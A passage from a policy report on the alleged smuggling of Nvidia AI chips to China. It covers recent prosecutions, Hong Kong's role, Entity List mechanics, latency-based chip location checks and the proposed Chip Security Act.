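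Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Gong and Yuan were awaiting a jury trial in early 2026. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), published on 1 December, mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not match them to defendants. It is therefore unclear whether Hsu has been sentenced or Gong and Yuan have been tried.

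### How much reached China, and at what price

The $160 million figure most often cited for the Hao Global case is the value of the chips Hsu exported or tried to export. He agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). He paid only about $53 million of that. Investigators estimated that about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

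Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, about a quarter of the 7,032 GPUs Hsu ordered. At the price of his first order, those chips would be worth $40 million. The remaining difference from the investigators' $50 million could come from rounding, more expensive chips, or shipments not counted in the plea deal.

The second order also provides rare evidence of what smuggled chips cost at the start of the chain. Hsu was paying Lenovo $55.6 million for 2,400 GPUs, or about $23,200 each. The $103 million shipment from Hong Kong that a trader described to the New York Times held more than 2,000 chips, so each cost at most $51,500, or 2.2 times Hsu's price.

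The two prices are not strictly comparable, because Hsu was buying baseboards while the trader was selling whole servers, which also contain processors, memory and networking equipment. The trader was also arranging delivery for April 2024, nine months before Hsu's order, and two-thirds of Hsu's GPUs were the newer H200. By Epoch AI's approximate valuation, the trader's shipment was worth about $50 million at manufacturers' prices, which suggests that smuggling roughly doubled the price. Even if only half the gap between the two prices were profit, an order the size of Hsu's second would earn about $34 million. With profits that large, paying $1 million to recover $30 million worth of hardware made financial sense.

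On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s, which were among the smuggled chips, to China. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop for *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* that prosecutors still had to enforce the law as it had stood, and that a black market sends chips to unknown users even when a legal market exists. Her second point matters more for compute governance because a licence application at least names a customer, whereas the Hao Global files do not identify who would have used most of the chips.

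### ALX Solutions, Florida and Earthmade

In August 2025 federal prosecutors in California charged two people connected with ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, with exporting restricted GPUs without licences. Epoch AI puts the quantity at about 1,600 H100s. Hong Kong features in the allegations as a source of payment. The company declared Singapore and Malaysia as the destinations, but prosecutors alleged that the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China rather than from the declared recipients.

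Three months later, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering. They alleged that the group bought GPUs through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never completed a property deal, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the group allegedly exported 400 A100s, that agents stopped the export of 50 H200s, and that payments from China totaled $3.89 million. Neither the payments nor the shipping route has any apparent connection to Hong Kong.

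The newest case is much larger. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on a three-count indictment for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) identified him as Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer and dated the shipments to 2023 and 2024. Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) reported that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore.

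### Super Micro, Megaspeed and Hong Kong's place in the trade

The largest prosecution, which began in March 2026, involves Super Micro's servers. Prosecutors allege that company co-founder Wally Liaw, former Taiwan office head Steven Chang, and Taiwanese broker Willy Sun arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. That company allegedly lacked the capacity to use most of them and served as a front for buyers in China. The indictment traces $510 million of the servers to China in April and May 2025, about ten times the value of what investigators believe Hsu successfully smuggled.

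The alleged deception extended to inspections. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, but prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and the real machines had already gone to China. According to EconoTimes, a recording from December shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department visit.

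Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate US export controls, according to a court filing of 9 October cited in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang remains at large, and they have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. In Taiwan, Keelung prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

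The allegations against Singapore's Megaspeed are weaker. Epoch AI drew them from press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 might have gone to China, or they might have been in transit or in storage, and the inventory gap alone is not enough to tell which.

Epoch AI's count of alleged diversions makes it possible to compare most of the cases in one unit:

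| Case | Alleged quantity (H100-equivalents) | Hong Kong's apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | None |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | None |
| $103 million shipment | 2,000 | Passage |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Passage, company and payment |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | Payment |
| Florida | 126 | None |

Cases with a known Hong Kong connection account for about 5,400 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's full list, or 2%. Excluding the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, the share would be nearly a fifth.

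These cases are also a skewed sample. American agents are most likely to detect goods that leave the United States or that an American company sells, and Hsu's scheme was unusual in running through American warehouses. A Hong Kong firm that bought servers from a reseller in Taiwan and drove them to Shenzhen would leave far less evidence that American agents could obtain. Smugglers also have good reason to keep Hong Kong off American export forms. Accounts of the Florida, Earthmade and Super Micro cases trace the hardware as far as Southeast Asia but contain little detail about how it entered China. Hsu's first shipment also went to Southeast Asia, and then to Hong Kong.

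## Blacklisting companies, checking buyers and tracking chips

Prosecutions usually begin after the chips have shipped. To stop a sale beforehand, BIS relies on sellers to refuse suspicious customers. The Entity List is its best-known way of telling sellers whom to refuse.

### How a listing works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. BIS can put a listing into force without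 prior notice.

Once BIS lists a company, anyone sending US-controlled goods in a deal involving that company needs a licence, which BIS normally refuses. The seller is responsible for getting the licence. The listed company can keep trading in Hong Kong, whose government does not act on other countries' unilateral sanctions.

Blacklisting a Hong Kong company adds little control over an H100 shipped to Hong Kong, because the shipment already needed a licence that BIS would presumptively deny. Blacklisting matters more when the company is the buyer or middleman for chips going to someone else in another country, or when it buys ordinary electronics that would otherwise need no licence.

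A listing's weakness is that it attaches to a name. Registering a new Hong Kong company takes days and costs a few hundred dollars, while the committee has to assemble evidence against each one. A seller who screens customers against the list will find nothing on a company formed last month. Company names may also differ very little. In November 2024 BIS listed both Woke Trading H.K. Limited and Woke Trading Hongkong Limited for sending controlled goods to Russia.

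### Blacklisted offices

In June 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses, rather than company names, to the Entity List. A seller needs a licence if any buyer, consignee or end user gives one of these addresses, whatever the company is called. *Hong Kong Addresses Added to Entity List*, a running guide by Heinichen and Dulberg for the electronics trade group ERAI, records three more addresses in August 2024, four that autumn and three in October 2025, for a total of 18.

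BIS gave no reason related to AI chips for listing any of the addresses. It announced the first eight as part of measures against Russia's war in Ukraine, and tied the next seven to "significant transshipment of sensitive goods to Russia". The three from October 2025 belonged to the procurement network of Emily Liu, whom the US Treasury had already sanctioned for supporting an Iranian military electronics company.

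The listings can still catch a GPU smuggler by accident, because the licence requirement for the four addresses listed in autumn 2024 covers everything on the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of goods with specific technical controls. That list includes advanced AI chips. The requirement also covers some everyday goods that Russia's military wants.

Moving office takes slightly longer and costs slightly more than registering a new name. Five of the 18 addresses are in one building, the Ho King Commercial Centre in Mong Kok. BIS listed an office on its sixteenth floor in June 2024, and rooms 1605 and 1605A 16 months later. Each entry covers a room or a floor rather than the whole tower, presumably because blacklisting the tower would affect dozens of uninvolved tenants. Even listing a single room can affect uninvolved companies, since a company-services firm may let hundreds of clients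 use its address.

### Hong Kong companies listed over computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also listed Hong Kong companies for reasons more closely related to AI. In March 2025 it added two Hong Kong subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, and four of the group's other companies to the Entity List. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) cites their contribution to supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods. The licence requirement also covers certain foreign-made products, which matters because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan.

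The two subsidiaries share a suite in Kowloon Bay, but they are not shell companies, as Fortune Global may have been. Inspur has customers, staff and a brand, so it cannot change its name each time BIS blacklists it. Blacklists work best against companies like this. However, the notice concerns what the Inspur group was building and does not allege that either Hong Kong subsidiary smuggled GPUs to others.

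The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added several more Hong Kong companies to its Entity List in September 2025. According to its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), Hua Ke Supply Chain (HK) and Hua Ke Logistics (HK) had helped divert goods to sanctioned customers, including Iran's military, and Hong Kong DEMX developed engineering software for Chinese military contractors. The company closest to the AI trade was the Hong Kong arm of the chip designer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. BIS cited the group's role in China's advanced computing industry and its supplies to the military. BIS did not accuse any of these companies of diverting Nvidia chips.

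### Owners and third countries

The list also had a gap, because blacklisting a parent company did not automatically cover its subsidiaries. BIS blacklisted Inspur Group in March 2023, two years before it named these six subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule to close such gaps by automatically extending a listing to any company at least half owned by listed parties.

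The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025, after a trade truce between Washington and Beijing. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, sellers will then have to find out who owns their customers as well as check the customers' names.

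Even if the rule had been in force, it would probably have missed Fortune Global, whose owner on paper was an individual. An owner can avoid an ownership test by putting the company in a friend's name. The rule is better suited to corporate groups that publish their structure. Elb International, the Hong Kong buyer in the Vietnamese customs records, has a parent of this kind, but the rule would cover Elb only if BIS listed that parent.

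The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded more directly to front companies in Southeast Asia in November 2026. Since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS cited the risk of diversion. The rule also covers data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presents this part as a way to stop Chinese customers from renting chips they may not import.

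The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to qualifying end users with headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. This gives smugglers an incentive to set up front companies in the United States, as the Florida defendants allegedly did.

### Warning signs and site visits

On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance on warning signs that someone is diverting AI chips. BIS advises sellers to find out who owns a new customer, whether the company was formed after the controls began in October 2022, and whether the data centre has enough power and cooling for the servers ordered.

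The guidance creates no new offence, but a company that ignored a published warning sign will find it harder to plead ignorance. Hao Global's long dormancy would have been a reason to ask questions under the guidance, though Hsu lied when Lenovo did ask some.

BIS can send someone to check on a buyer in person. It had 11 export control officers stationed abroad in 2025, and it completed about 1,400 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2024, covering every kind of controlled product from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. If those 11 officers had done all the checks themselves, each would have made about 130 that year. A single check may be a large job, since the Super Micro case allegedly involved more than 2,000 dummy servers.

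In mainland China, BIS must arrange its visits through the Ministry of Commerce, whose officials accompany the inspectors, so the company has warning. Since October 2022, if a government stalls a visit for 60 days, BIS can put the unchecked company on its Unverified List, which restricts trade with it. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. This policy gives Beijing a reason to allow visits, but it doesn't help if the chips were declared for Malaysia and nobody knows which building in China to ask to inspect.

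Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had looked into shipments to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, which had blocked some of its inspections. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping some of the boxes from its inspectors. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating.

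### From governing sales to governing chips

These tools all regulate the sale, based on who the buyer is, who owns it and what it says it will do with the chips. The smuggling cases showed that officials could count chips at the factory and still lose track of them two resales later, a problem for compute governance, which was supposed to rely on hardware being countable.

One proposal is a chip registry that would record the serial number and owner of every advanced GPU and require an update at each resale, so that an inspector in Malaysia, for example, would know which chips should be there. The registry would expose an owner who could not produce the chips, but detecting a false entry would still require a visit. Another proposal would make the checks advised in May 2025 mandatory for sellers. A third would give whistleblowers a share of any fine. This may be the cheapest option, because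 smuggling on this scale involves many people who could report it. In the Hao Global case, the worker who had doubts about relabelling GPUs had no financial reason to report those doubts.

Location verification would have the chip itself supply evidence. In the most discussed version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

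maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 150 kilometres between the chip and the reference server. Suppose an exporter declares a server for Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a reference server in Singapore. If the reply takes 7 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,050 kilometres of Singapore and the declaration is plausible. A reply from Hong Kong, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds, and longer in practice because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum. A smuggler cannot shorten this delay, and relaying the message through a computer in Malaysia would only lengthen it, making the chip look further away.

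The method would therefore work well against the route Hsu used for his first shipment, from Singapore to Hong Kong, once the buyer switched the chips on. It would also have made the alleged deception of Super Micro's inspectors much harder, because a dummy server has no key to sign the reply, even if someone uses a hair dryer to move a real server's serial-number sticker onto it.

Location checks based on network delay would do poorly at detecting a chip's move from Hong Kong to the mainland. Central Hong Kong and central Shenzhen are about 30 kilometres apart, which adds around 0.3 milliseconds to a round trip in fibre, and ordinary network traffic can cause larger variations. This hardly matters for an unlicensed H100, since its presence in either city is a violation. To check a chip that may lawfully be in Hong Kong but not on the mainland, someone would have to keep a trusted server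 in or next to the Hong Kong data centre.

A bigger difficulty is that a chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a crate or in a military laboratory with no internet connection. Huang told the Senate that customers often leave servers boxed for weeks or months before installing them, so a missing reply might mean smuggling or just a construction delay. Regulators could set a deadline for the first reply and send inspectors when it passed, so those 11 officers would at least know where to go. They could also require a chip to stop working if it failed to report, but foreign buyers fear a remote off switch. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied having built any.

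A new tracking requirement would do little about GPUs already in China, because their owners have no reason to install software that reports them. Anyone who managed to extract a chip's secret key could also have another machine respond in the chip's place.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of verification. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require that exported chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether they have been diverted.

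The phrase could cover more than a ping of the sort described above. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that inspections of facilities or attestations by companies would also qualify. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. If it chose attestations, the law would mostly add another form that front companies could falsify. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a company that knows the date can move the evidence, which is close to what the Super Micro indictment describes.

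Whether pings are feasible has been disputed, at least in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is one supporter's recollection. But the timing method relies on known physics, and the remaining doubts are about tampering, cost and what to do when a chip does not reply.

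By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Its backers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that Beijing had objected in July, when the plan to add three export control measures became public. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that his was the last approval needed, and cited a Bloomberg report that leaders could release the full package within days. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China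 for at least 18 months.

### Is enforcement worth the trouble?

Huang's testimony gave the main argument that tracking is futile. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This differed markedly from Nvidia's position in July 2025. But he said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", in a supply chain too complicated for Nvidia to follow.

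Sceptics also argue that a determined state will get the few thousand chips its military needs whatever the rules are, and that tracking may drive honest customers towards Chinese suppliers. Both points have some merit. Controls that let a few chips through can't keep every server out of a defence university, and buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf may dislike hardware that Washington can track.

The complexity argument is weaker. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases dominate Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Super Micro is a major server maker, and Nvidia was already inspecting Megaspeed's stock. If the allegations are even roughly right, a handful of very large customers matter far more than all the small Hong Kong trading companies together. Pings and surprise visits work best on large customers with fixed data centres, so better enforcement could make a cluster of 50,000 smuggled GPUs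 hard to assemble without stopping every shipment.

### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

Washington has meanwhile permitted some of the sales it had restricted. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow H200 exports to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, AsiaOne reported. Beijing then became the obstacle, because it wants its technology companies to rely less on American hardware.

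The Information reported that Chinese officials told companies in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, and that total approvals might stay below 200,000. Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. By August ByteDance and Tencent had taken their first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. The lack of power is plausible, because the roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources counted in Hong Kong in November would draw about 420 megawatts at their maximum of 700 watts each, excluding cooling.

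If the 200,000 ceiling holds, two-thirds of that stockpile will have no buyers on the mainland. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 chips each. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the American rules.

The small quantities of chips that Reuters' sources described moving through intermediaries are therefore harder to classify than the H100s of 2024. Smuggling an H200 to a customer Washington has approved may evade only Beijing's import limits, while smuggling one to anyone else may also breach the American licence. A ping that placed the chip in Shenzhen could not distinguish the two cases, because it would not show who was using the chip.
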